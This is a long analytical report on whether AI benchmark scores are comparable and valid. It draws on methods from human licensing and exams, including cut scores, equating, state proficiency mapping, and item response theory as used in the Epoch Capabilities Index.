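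The benchmark scores also didn't reflect a difference between companies' models. On the 95 tasks in METR's study, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests for 60, GPT-5 for 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 63, so the three models looked about equal. In the reviews, GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. A team that wanted code it could merge without much editing would have had good reason to prefer one of the Claude models, but couldn't have learned this from the scores.

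Each model in the study had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems, and does not present the gap as a fundamental limit on the models' abilities. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap should not be applied to current models.

Newer benchmarks try to measure acceptability directly. One is FrontierCode, which Lu, Pan and colleagues presented for the coding company Cognition in June 2026 (*Introducing FrontierCode*). In a later version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the model receives a real problem from an open-source project, and its solution has to pass hidden tests and meet criteria written by maintainers. The criteria cover whether the code behaves correctly, whether it damages existing functions, how clean it is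 and whether it follows the project's conventions.

According to *FrontierCode* (2026), by the software vendor Hyrax, the best model at launch scored 13.4% on the hardest group of tasks. Hyrax presented this as proof that maintainers would reject 86.6% of the model's changes. That holds at most for the hardest tasks, and the maintainers wrote their criteria in advance instead of judging each change as a whole. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0. The benchmark had changed, so the difference between the two scores does not measure progress. Still, a FrontierCode score is probably a better guide to usable work than the share of tests passed on SWE-bench Verified.

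### When the best models tie

Even a valid benchmark stops being useful for comparing the leading models once they all score about the same. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems achievable, and stagnated if the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level. The tie at 62 that Mowshowitz noted on Artificial Analysis's index looks more like stagnation.

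To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best and the fifth-best score by its standard error, giving a ratio R, and calculate

S = exp(−R²).

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation. Benchmarks tended to be more saturated if they were older and less saturated if they had more items. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks did this, so the evidence is weak.

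The count of 29 depends heavily on one assumption. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a benchmark with n items had only √n items, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. A 500-item benchmark therefore counts as having about 22 items. If its best model scores 80% and its fifth-best 77%, S is 0.94, which they class as very high saturation. With all 500 items in the formula, S would be 0.26, which they class as low. In their own checks, using the actual number of items hardly changes the order of the benchmarks, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stay in the same class. One can reasonably conclude that saturation is common, but not that it affects exactly half of all benchmarks.

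Saturation is good news if the benchmark is valid and the models have mastered the task, but it can also hide differences that a stricter scoring rule would reveal. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam scored within two points of each other on a single try, but the first and last of them were 12 points apart when they had to be consistent. With 136 families of questions, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

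Leaderboards can also avoid ranking one model above another when their scores are too close. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes an early leaderboard for the benchmark that gave each model a rank equal to one plus the number of models that were significantly better. One model counted as significantly better than another only if their 95% intervals did not overlap. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, this cautious rule requires a gap of about 7.8 points, whereas a direct test of the difference would require about 5.5. Some models would share a rank although one is probably better, but readers would see far fewer rankings based on noise.

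### Can a flawed benchmark still rank systems?

A customer can choose between two models without a theory of programming ability, as long as the model with the higher score usually does better on the customer's own work. METR similarly says of its study that people can still use benchmarks to compare models. If SWE-bench Verified scores were 24 points too high for every model, they would overstate how useful the models are but still rank them correctly.

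*CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgements with those of people in published psychology experiments, found that leading models tend to succeed and fail on the same experiments. Their relative order was therefore more stable than their absolute level of agreement with humans. This is limited evidence about other benchmarks and models, because it comes from one benchmark and the detailed comparison involved only two models.

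The argument works when a benchmark's faults affect all the systems about equally and the gap between the scores is larger than chance and the remaining faults could produce. It fails if one model has seen more of the answers, or if a model is weak at something users care about but the test doesn't measure, as GPT-5 was in METR's study. It also fails when the reader needs to know how good a system is, not just which of two is better. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon learns little from its rank, because even the weakest of five models may be dangerous.

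Comparing several benchmarks can show whether a ranking reflects the intended ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two standard criteria, which come from psychology. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning, such as MATH and FrontierMath, should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less closely with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If mathematics scores rose and fell exactly in line with scores on every other kind of test, they might reflect only general capability. Such scores could be good enough for choosing an all-purpose assistant, but they would not support a claim about mathematics in particular.

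A customer can also check a ranking by testing both models on a sample of real work. Suppose a company tries two models on 100 of its own tasks, and the first model solves 25 that the second doesn't, while the second solves 10 that the first doesn't. The first model leads by 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 26. A hundred tasks are too few to measure the difference precisely, but here they are enough to choose a model.

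## How do exams, licences and skill standards keep results comparable?

Patients and employers have to rely on something they can see, such as a degree, a licence or an exam result, because a patient can't try out two surgeons and an employer usually finds out how good an applicant is only after hiring them. A company choosing between two AI models, however, can first try both on a hundred of its own tasks.

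Economists call this a signal. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) set out when employers can learn from one. The main condition, according to *Signaling and Screening* (2009), a set of LSE lecture notes, is that the signal costs less for more productive people.

In Spence's best-known example, low-ability workers produce 1 unit of value and high-ability workers produce 2. Each year of education costs a low-ability worker 1 unit, in money and effort, and a high-ability worker half a unit. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1. Low-ability workers find this worthwhile only if the requirement is less than one year, and high-ability workers only if it is less than two. If the requirement is between one and two years, only high-ability workers meet it, so employers can tell the groups apart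 perfectly even though the model assumes that education teaches nothing useful.

A requirement of 1.1 years separates low-ability from high-ability workers just as well as one of 1.9 years, so employers in different places may settle on different requirements. Employers learn nothing from the signal, however, if low-ability workers can get it at the same cost as everyone else, for example by buying the answers to an exam. If a year of education cost them half a unit too, they would meet any requirement below two years.

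To try to prevent both problems, professions work out what the job requires, write a test plan, control how candidates take the test, set a passing score, adjust scores for differences between test versions, and have outsiders inspect the certifier.

### From the job to the test plan

A licence is a government's permission to work in an occupation. Certification is usually voluntary and often marks more advanced skill, although *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) mentions exceptions such as teaching, where it can be mandatory. A licensing exam is designed to identify who is competent enough to practise safely. It is not designed to predict how well someone will do in a job or to rank the people who pass. Employers can therefore compare candidates by whether they passed, but have much less reason to prefer one who scored 85 to one who scored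 80.

Exam makers begin with a job analysis, also called a practice analysis. In the most common version, experts list the profession's tasks, and a representative sample of practitioners rate how often they do each task and how much it matters. Suppose nurses report that they give injections every day and that mistakes can kill, but that they fill in a certain form only once a month and can easily correct mistakes on it. The exam should then have many more questions about injections than about the form.

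The results help determine a test plan, or blueprint, which sets each topic's share of the exam. If the plan gives 30 of 100 questions to drug safety, every version of the exam has 30 drug safety questions, so a candidate in March cannot get an easier mix of topics than one in June.

Margolis and colleagues warn that a long list of separate tasks can miss skills such as critical thinking. Some professions therefore use a grid. In medicine, the rows might be settings, such as the emergency department, and the columns might be competencies, such as communication. Exam makers still have to decide which parts of the grid their format can test.

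The tools that candidates use can also distort what an exam measures. The US exam for architects used to include design problems that candidates solved in simplified drawing software. The exam's makers removed these problems, partly because architects' roles had changed and partly because of doubts about the software's relevance to the job.

A certificate can mislead people even if the exam behind it was good. If a doctor takes an exam that covers only breast cancer and receives a certificate in general oncology, a patient with another cancer can't tell that the exam left out their disease.

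### Secure and uniform administration

A test plan is of little use if some candidates see the questions in advance. Margolis and colleagues describe a 2006 case in which an employee of a company that prepared people for the bar exam, the US licensing exam for lawyers, tried to carry questions out of the exam on scratch paper. Investigators found about 100 stolen questions, and a court ruled that the company had infringed copyright. Its customers' scores would have reflected their access to the questions as well as their knowledge of law.

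Test centres check candidates' identity, scramble the order of questions and film the room. They also record how long each answer takes, since a candidate who answers hard questions unusually fast may have seen them before. Some certification programmes now let people answer questions at home throughout the year and show them the correct answer right after each one. These programmes need new questions every year and have more trouble telling who helped with the answers.

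Uniform conditions also include the time limit. In a 2007 case, a supervisor reported that a candidate for a school principal's certificate had twice refused to stop writing when time was up. The testing company cancelled her score, and a court upheld the decision.

But exam conditions do not have to be identical for everyone. US law requires exam boards to make reasonable accommodations for candidates with disabilities. Extra time can help a candidate with a reading disability show their legal knowledge, but a board need not make a change that alters the skill the exam is meant to measure. Boards can disagree about which changes do that. West Virginia's board gave one law graduate with a reading disability one and a half times the usual time for its bar exam and refused to give him double. A court agreed with the board, but Kentucky gave him double time for its own exam, so his results in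 the two states would have been obtained under different conditions.

A more difficult case involved a visually impaired student at a chiropractic college. In 2014 a court ruled that the college had to provide a sighted assistant to read and interpret X-rays for him. The assistant removes an irrelevant obstacle if chiropractors can delegate this work in practice, but otherwise lets the student avoid part of the job. The college and its critics could not tell which was true from the exam alone, because it depends on what the job requires.

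### Angoff's method

Licensing boards most often set the passing score with a version of Angoff's method. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just qualified, and each expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The panel adds up each expert's estimates and averages the totals to get the passing score.

Suppose the panel's average estimates for five questions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The cut score is their sum:

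0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 3.2.

A barely qualified candidate would get 3.2 of the five questions right on average. Each question is marked right or wrong, so the board has to set the pass mark at either 3 or 4. If the answers are independent of one another, this candidate would pass 77% of the time with a pass mark of 3 and only 39% with a pass mark of 4.

Rounding matters much less in a long exam. With 100 questions in the same mixture, the cut score is 64. But the barely qualified candidate would still fail almost half the time, since the cut score is also their average score. A better candidate who averages 70 would fail about 6% of the time. A board that thinks licensing an incompetent person is worse than turning away a competent one can raise the cut score, but that is a policy decision that can't be made from the judges' estimates.

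The method's main weakness is its reliance on experts' estimates. Experts who qualified decades ago may expect too much because they have forgotten how little a new practitioner knows, or too little because they underestimate how hard candidates study for the exam. Margolis and colleagues suggest showing the judges what share of candidates would fail under their proposed cut score. In the Hofstee method, judges also state the lowest and highest failure rates they would accept. Considering failure rates can reveal an absurd cut score, such as one that fails 80% of a normally competent group. But it also makes the standard depend partly on who takes the exam, although a licence is supposed to show that a person is competent regardless of the other candidates' ability.

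Angoff's method gives a board a reasoned and documented standard, but it does not make that standard equal to another board's. Two panels can follow the method faithfully and still reach different cut scores.

### Equating two versions

Exam boards need new questions for security, but new questions are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones. The International Association of Forensic Nurses' *Performance standards and the standard setting process* (2021) explains the usual solution, which is to set the standard on a base version and anchor later versions to it. The statistical adjustment used to anchor them is called equating.

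Suppose two equivalent groups take forms X and Y of an exam. Scores on X have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread, of 10. Scores on Y have a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 8. The groups are equally able, so Y must be easier on average. Linear equating treats two scores as equivalent if they are the same number of standard deviations from their means:

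y = 65 + (8/10) × (x − 60).

A score of 70 on X is one standard deviation above the mean, so it corresponds to 73 on Y.

If the cut score on form X is 64, the equated cut score on form Y is 68.2. If a board kept 64 for both forms and scores followed a bell-shaped distribution, about 34% of candidates would pass form X and 55% would pass form Y, even though the second group was no more competent.

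The calculation is simple but works only under strict conditions. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) reserves the word "equating" for test forms that follow the same blueprint, have about the same difficulty and reliability, are taken under the same standardised conditions and serve the same purpose. The SAT, an American college admissions test, meets these conditions, so a score of 600 means much the same whichever form a student took.

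Different versions, or forms, of an exam should be equally reliable, meaning that scores vary by chance to the same degree, so that candidates have no reason to prefer one form. If two forms have the same average difficulty, a weak candidate is more likely to pass by luck on the less reliable one. Adjusting the mean and standard deviation of the scores does not remove this advantage.

The groups also have to be equivalent, and the surest way to achieve this is to give each candidate one of the two forms at random. If stronger candidates took form Y, some of the five-point difference in means would reflect their ability, and the formula would adjust their scores unfairly.

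When random assignment isn't possible, boards can put a shared set of questions, called an anchor, in both forms. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists this among the standard designs for collecting data. If the group that took Y also did better on the anchor, statisticians can estimate how much of the difference in scores came from the candidates. The anchor has to cover the same content as the full forms, and it stops working if its questions leak.

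Small professions also have few candidates, and some certificates attract fewer than 50 a year. If 50 people took each form in the example, the five-point difference in means would have a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 8.5 points. The board would know that Y was probably easier, but not precisely how much easier.

Tests that don't meet the conditions can still be linked in weaker ways. One of these, projection, predicts a person's score on one test from their score on another. In 1997, when Virginia changed from one commercial school test to another, 596 pupils in grade 8 took both mathematics tests. The correlation between their scores was high, at 0.81, but a pupil one standard deviation above average on the first test would still have a predicted score only 0.81 standard deviations above average on the second. Predicting back from that score gives 0.66 on the first test, not the original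 1. Projected scores are therefore useful as predictions but, unlike equated scores, are not interchangeable.

### Who checks the certifier?

Candidates and employers can't inspect most of this chain, so professions also rely on accreditation, in which an accreditor examines the certifier that tests people.

The main international standard for certifiers of people is ISO/IEC 17024. It aims to make certifiers work consistently and reliably, and accreditors can base their assessments on it. ISO (2026), the international standards body, published the third edition in March. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 17024:2026* (2026), the new edition adds requirements for certifiers that use artificial intelligence in their work. The accreditor IAS, in its *ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Transition Policy* (2026), gives the certifiers it oversees until March 27, 2029 to be assessed against the new edition.

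*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* gives detailed guidance on the tests themselves. Three American associations, for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME), have published it jointly since 1966. Margolis and colleagues cite its advice that test developers survey practitioners when deciding what a credentialing exam should cover.

Accreditation supports the claim that a certifier follows sound procedures, but it doesn't make two certifiers' results equivalent. Several organisations may certify crane operators or personal trainers, and each could be impartial and consistent while using its own test plan and passing score. An employer would have good reason to trust their certificates more than unaccredited ones, but still wouldn't know which was hardest to get.

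### Fifty meanings of "proficient"

Federal law requires each US state to test its pupils in reading and mathematics and to report how many are proficient. Each state sets its own standard for proficiency, and the states do not all use the same test or cut score, so the same label can mean different levels of performance in different states.

The federal government also runs a test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), on samples of pupils in every state. Researchers use it to compare the states' standards. If 70% of pupils in a school meet the state standard, the researchers find the NAEP score that 70% of its pupils reach, for example 241. They then combine the results from all the state's schools that took part in NAEP to get the NAEP equivalent of the state's standard. This is a form of equipercentile linking, which matches scores by the share of people who reach them.

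Yee and Cramer (2026), in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, did this with results from 2022. The technical notes from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) give the score for each state. In grade 4 reading, where NAEP scores run from 0 to 500, a selection looks like this:

| Standard | NAEP score |
|---|---|
| "Proficient" in Virginia | 193 |
| "Proficient" in Iowa | 197 |
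| NAEP Basic | 208 |
| "Proficient" in Texas | 215 |
| "Proficient" in New York | 227 |
| NAEP Proficient | 238 |
| "Proficient" in Massachusetts | 242 |

The proficiency standards of Virginia and Massachusetts are 49 points apart on the NAEP scale, more than the 30 points between NAEP's own Basic and Proficient levels. A typical pupil at 220 would count as proficient in Virginia and Texas but not in New York or Massachusetts. In 2013 the gap between the highest and lowest state standards was larger, at 76 points.

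The mapping isn't exact, because state tests and NAEP cover somewhat different skills. Seven states used the same reading test with the same standard, so they should all map to one number, but the estimates range from 221 in Idaho to 228 in Vermont. That range gives a rough idea of the error. A seven-point difference between two states may therefore be only error, but a 49-point difference is far too large to explain this way.

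An outsider can't compare "72% proficient" in one state with "50% proficient" in another, because states set their own standards. A state may have good reasons to set a lower standard, and Yee and Cramer do not treat the NAEP levels as more valid than the states' own. NAEP Proficient does not mean performance at grade level.

A state can also change what its own label means. Oklahoma reported in 2024 that the share of fourth graders proficient in reading had risen by 24 percentage points in two years. FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* reports that the state had lowered its standard and that officials did not disclose this when they released the scores. State records showed that under the old standard, the 2024 results would have been the same as in 2023 or slightly worse. New York and Wisconsin also reported gains after lowering their standards.

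The federal mapping independently supports the view that Oklahoma's sudden gains came from a lower standard. The state's standard for grade 4 reading mapped to 240 in 2022, just above NAEP Proficient. In NCES's *2024 preliminary findings*, it falls in the Basic range. The preliminary method is less precise, but the drop is unlikely to have coincided with the gains by chance.

### Could statistics replace a common test?

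In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Some opponents suggested that statisticians could link the existing tests instead, so that every state could keep its own. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on scientific questions, whether this was possible. Its report, *Uncommon Measures* (1999), concluded that it generally was not possible.

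The committee found that it was not feasible to put all the existing state and commercial tests on a single scale, or to report individual pupils' results from all these tests on the NAEP scale. Reducing the number of tests did not help much unless the remaining ones were very similar. The National Research Council's *Executive Summary* explains that it is often possible to calculate a link between tests that produces misleading scores. For example, a formula could convert reading scores into mathematics scores, but the converted scores would be a poor measure of a pupil's mathematics.

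The strongest evidence for linking came from the Anchor Test Study of the early 1970s, which linked eight commercial reading tests. These made up almost 90% of the reading tests that states were using. Researchers gave pairs of the tests to 21 groups of about 5,000 pupils each, and the resulting links were reasonably accurate. But the project cost a million dollars, and by the time the results came out, publishers had changed the tests so much that the links were obsolete.

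Later tests differed more in content and format than the reading tests of the 1970s, so linking them would have been even harder. A link that works well for a whole population can also fail for individuals. In North Carolina, researchers used results from 2,824 pupils to link the state's mathematics test to NAEP. They could predict statewide results with only modest error, but had to adjust the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. Pupils with the same state score would therefore have had different predicted NAEP scores depending on their ethnicity, which would be unacceptable in an individual's school report.

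Links between tests can also drift because of how people use the tests. Teachers have a reason to prepare pupils for a state test that brings rewards or penalties, while little depends on a pupil's NAEP result. Scores in Kentucky and North Carolina rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP. With a conversion table from the first year, some of the effect of this preparation would have looked like progress on NAEP.

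California considered letting school districts choose from a list of linked tests, with money for schools that did well. Critics feared that districts would choose whichever test best matched what they already taught. The state dropped the plan and used one test for everyone.

These conclusions are compatible with the later mapping of state standards, which estimates one number for a whole state, such as Virginia's 193, and repeats the estimate whenever new results come out. *Uncommon Measures* mainly examined whether a pupil's score on one test could stand in for a score on another, which requires the tests to be much more alike.

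### When a standard is only a written description

Britain designed its National Vocational Qualifications (NVQs) to give workplace skills a shared meaning without a common exam. The government set up a national council for them in 1986, and industry bodies wrote the standards. Each NVQ listed what a competent worker should be able to do and in what circumstances. An assessor, often at the candidate's own workplace or college, watched the candidate work or read a folder of evidence and decided whether they met each requirement.

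Assessors could interpret the same words differently. If a standard says that a worker must "deal with complaints effectively", one assessor may accept a polite apology for a late delivery, while another expects the worker to calm an angry customer and find out what went wrong. The standard's writers could add more detail, but assessors then had to interpret the new details too. Alison Wolf, an education researcher who studied the system, called this a never-ending spiral of specification. Assessors need shared examples of good and bad work, and some way to check that they judge the same work alike.

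Financial incentives made consistent assessment harder. In the 1990s, government training programmes paid providers partly according to how many trainees gained qualifications, so some organisations lost money when they failed the trainees they assessed. External verifiers checked samples of the assessments, but they had no common exam to help them identify assessors who were too generous.

Employers had limited reason to reward such a certificate. Economists who later compared workers' earnings found that lower-level NVQs brought little or no extra pay on average. This suggests that a national label and a detailed written standard were not enough to send a strong signal to employers. It does not prove that the assessments were poor, because people who took these qualifications may have had weaker job prospects for other reasons.

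The United States tried something similar with the National Skill Standards Board, which Congress created in 1994. The board divided the economy into 15 sectors and encouraged employers, unions and educators to agree on voluntary standards for each. It finished only a few sets before it closed in 2003. Employers had little reason to mention the standards in job advertisements because too few workers were certified, and workers had little reason to seek a certificate that employers did not ask for. The board's manufacturing partnership survived as a separate organisation that tests and certifies production workers.

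### Credentials that keep people out

The strictest systems also have drawbacks. Medieval guilds controlled who could enter a trade, which affected prices and wages, and critics say licences still protect existing practitioners from competition. Margolis and colleagues cite estimates that the number of licensed professions in the United States grew from more than 800 in 1982 to more than 1,100 in 2015, covering about 30% of workers.

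Some licences have little to do with public safety. Utah's cosmetology board ordered a woman to stop braiding hair in African styles because she had no licence. In 2012 a court ruled that the board's interest in protecting the public did not extend to her hair braiding, so she could continue. A job analysis of hair braiding would have given little support for an exam on the rest of cosmetology.

A credential can also signal things other than skill. Suppose an able worker in Spence's example is poor, and has to borrow so much that a year of education costs 1 unit instead of half a unit. Like the low-ability workers, this worker would meet only a requirement of less than one year, so no requirement could admit the able but poor worker and keep the others out. Employers would see the missing credential and mistake the worker's lack of money for low ability.

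Employers sometimes use licensing exams for decisions that the exam makers did not plan for. In *Gulino v. Board of Education*, a long-running New York case, teachers had lost their jobs or missed out on permanent ones after failing a certification test. The court treated the test as an employment test, so its content had to relate to the job. In 2015 the court accepted the evidence that a new version met this requirement. The test's makers had commissioned an extensive job analysis for that version, but the court's own expert was not convinced.

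Voluntary certification does less harm than licensing when a test is imperfect. A customer can hire an uncertified personal trainer whose work they have seen, but can't legally hire an unlicensed surgeon. The case for licensing is strongest where customers can't judge the work themselves and a mistake could cause lasting harm.

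## Do the methods of exams and licences work for AI systems?

The simplest way to apply human testing methods to an AI model is to give it an exam written for people, as developers have done many times. Readers can then compare the model's score with those of thousands of human candidates, and most readers have some idea of what passing the exam means.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. Half of the available points are for 200 multiple-choice questions and half are for essays.

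The percentile was harder to defend than the score. The exam's makers do not publish percentiles, and most states publish only pass rates, since a licence depends on passing, not rank. OpenAI's technical report gave sources for its other percentiles but not for this one. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find its source. The best lead was a footnote by the researchers who ran the simulated exam, which mentioned a percentile chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts for a similar exam, and its February 2019 chart put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

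But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4 was therefore 34 points above the typical February candidate and only 16 above the typical July one. Martínez estimated its percentile against three other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
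| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows assume that scores follow a bell-shaped distribution. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, not the 45th, for the whole exam among those who passed. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers behind the original result rejected Martínez's conclusion. The 68th percentile for the whole exam is the most reliable of these figures because it comes from a published chart, although the Illinois exam was not quite identical to the uniform one. That figure is enough to show that "top 10%" depended on an unusually weak comparison group.

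Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice part and got the same score as OpenAI, 158 out of 200, but found several problems with how the essays had been graded. GPT-4 did significantly better on the multiple-choice questions when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning than when it contained only the question, a choice of formats that an exam board would not give human candidates.

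GPT-4 is long obsolete, and the dispute matters now mainly because the same mistake is easy to repeat. OpenAI reported the result of a pass-or-fail exam as a percentile, which requires a comparison group. The choice of group changed the percentile by more than 40 points for the same score.

### When an item measures something different in a model

Even a correct percentile would not have shown that GPT-4 was as good a lawyer as the people it outscored. Martínez points out that human candidates take the bar exam without books, while a model has been trained on so much text that it effectively takes the exam open-book.

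A correct answer to an exam question can be a good sign of much wider knowledge in a student but a poor one in a model. For example, a student who knows an obscure exception to the rule against hearsay has probably studied the whole law of evidence. A model may have been trained on a hundred study guides that explain the exception and still miss a hearsay problem in a client's long and confused story.

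Test designers call the missing property measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

Here X is the answers, ξ is the underlying trait or ability, y is a particular level of it, g is the test-taker's group, and F is the probability distribution of the answers. If you know someone's ability, learning their group should not help you predict their answers. If it does help, equal scores do not imply equal ability.

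To check whether a question favours models or people, a tester can compare models and people with the same overall score. If nearly all the models that score 70% answer a question on hearsay correctly, but only half of the people who score 70% do, the question is easier for models than for comparable people. A few questions that favour one group or the other matter little if their effects cancel out. If most of them favour models, a score of 70% indicates less ability in a model than in a person.

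Recent evidence suggests that people and models find different questions hard. NIST estimated how difficult each question in GPQA Diamond was for 22 leading models and found that the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty the question-writers had assigned. Questions labelled as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates or suitable for experts had almost the same median difficulty for the models. This is not conclusive, because the writers may also have misjudged how hard their questions were for people.

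The clearest example in Sühr and colleagues' paper is the personality test, which often pairs opposite statements, such as "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet", and reverses the marks for the second. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets a 4 for the first statement and a 2 for the second, for an average of 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score looks normal even though its answers contradict each other. Models trained to follow instructions have shown this pattern. A bar exam is much less vulnerable to it, because a test-taker that gives the same answer to every question fails.

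Research on whether skill tests carry over to AI systems is at an early stage. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares models' answers with a scale calibrated on people, and acknowledges that it has not established invariance between models and people. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines whether items keep their relative difficulty when a benchmark appears in several languages, and reports finding no earlier systematic work on this kind of invariance in benchmarks for language models. It also explains that the classical check requires groups of equal ability, but if the language itself changes how well models do, there is no independent measure of ability to match them on. This obstacle also affects comparisons with people.

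Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new tests for AI, though they accept that comparisons with people on human tests can be informative. Their conclusion goes too far for some purposes. If a publisher wants a model to answer multiple-choice law questions for a study guide, the exam score estimates how often the model will succeed, which is all the publisher needs. Invariance is essential when someone uses the score to infer a broader skill, as most readers of the bar exam result did.

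A licensing exam's test plan, which sets each topic's share of the questions, is easier to apply to AI systems than the exam itself. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts for almost six times as much in a simple average over all questions. A licensing board would need a job analysis to justify that ratio. Benchmark makers could also use a job analysis to set each topic's share.

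### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had taken different exams, has had more success with AI. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker gets an item right is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its slope. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a slope of 1, a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance and one two units above it has an 88% chance. A steeper slope means that the item separates test-takers near its own level more sharply, but it hardly distinguishes between those far above or far below it.

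Suppose two students each get half of their questions right, but the second student's questions are one unit harder. With a slope of 1, the second student's expected score on the first student's exam is 73%. This calculation requires knowing how much harder the second exam is, and that information has to come from test-takers who answered questions from both exams.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same formula to whole benchmarks. Here θ is a model's general capability, b is a benchmark's difficulty, and P is the model's expected score on the benchmark. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted all the scores.

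Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks on a common scale. If one model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the hard benchmark is about 2.2 units more difficult. A newer model that was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 73% is one unit more capable than the first. Its expected score on the easy benchmark is 96%. A chain of such overlaps can place GPT-4 on the same scale as models released years later, even after developers have stopped reporting the older benchmarks.

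Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula depends only on the differences between capability and difficulty, so the zero point and the unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed both by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the numbers needed for a prediction. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and the original ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both, so its expected scores are

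- WeirdML: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.08 × 4.6)) = 59%;
- ARC-AGI: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.21 × 4.6)) = 72%.

The order reverses for a model with an ECI of 140, which scores 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same ten-point gap in raw scores can therefore represent very different gaps in capability, depending on the benchmark.

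### What the scale assumes

The biggest assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false. In their results, Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Another analysis of almost the same data found a second dimension, which its author called "Claudiness", that describes models strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being excellent in its field.

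A single number per model still captures much of the variation in capability. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which they had not used in the fit. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while single benchmarks with enough data typically explained 62%.

The index's predictions of individual scores are less impressive. When Ho and colleagues used it to predict benchmark scores they had held back, the mean squared error was 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. A model predicted to score 59% could easily score 50% or 68%. That is accurate enough to follow progress over several years, but not to fill in a missing score in a developer's results table, where the gaps between rivals are often smaller than 10 points. By the National Research Council's standards for school tests, the index usefully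 predicts scores but does not equate the benchmarks.

Differences in harness make the problem worse. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up, but takes the rest from outside sources, which generally use different harnesses for different models. The formula has no term for the harness, so it treats any benefit from a better one as capability or noise. Suppose a better harness raises the model in the example by 8 points on both benchmarks. Its ECI would rise from 150 to about 154 if judged by WeirdML alone, or to about 152 if judged by ARC-AGI alone. At the index's launch, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so an error of 4 points is considerable.

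The real index would move less because it averages over many benchmarks. If harnesses help different companies on different benchmarks at random, most of the effect cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if one company consistently reports scores from its best harness while outsiders test its rivals with a plain one. In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues also used the highest score when a model had results in several settings, which favours models tested in more ways.

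Researchers looked for signs that developers had inflated the scores by training for particular benchmarks or choosing which results to report. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading companies report than on those they don't, equal to roughly two or three months of average progress. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be zero, but the test was not sensitive enough to rule out a modest effect.

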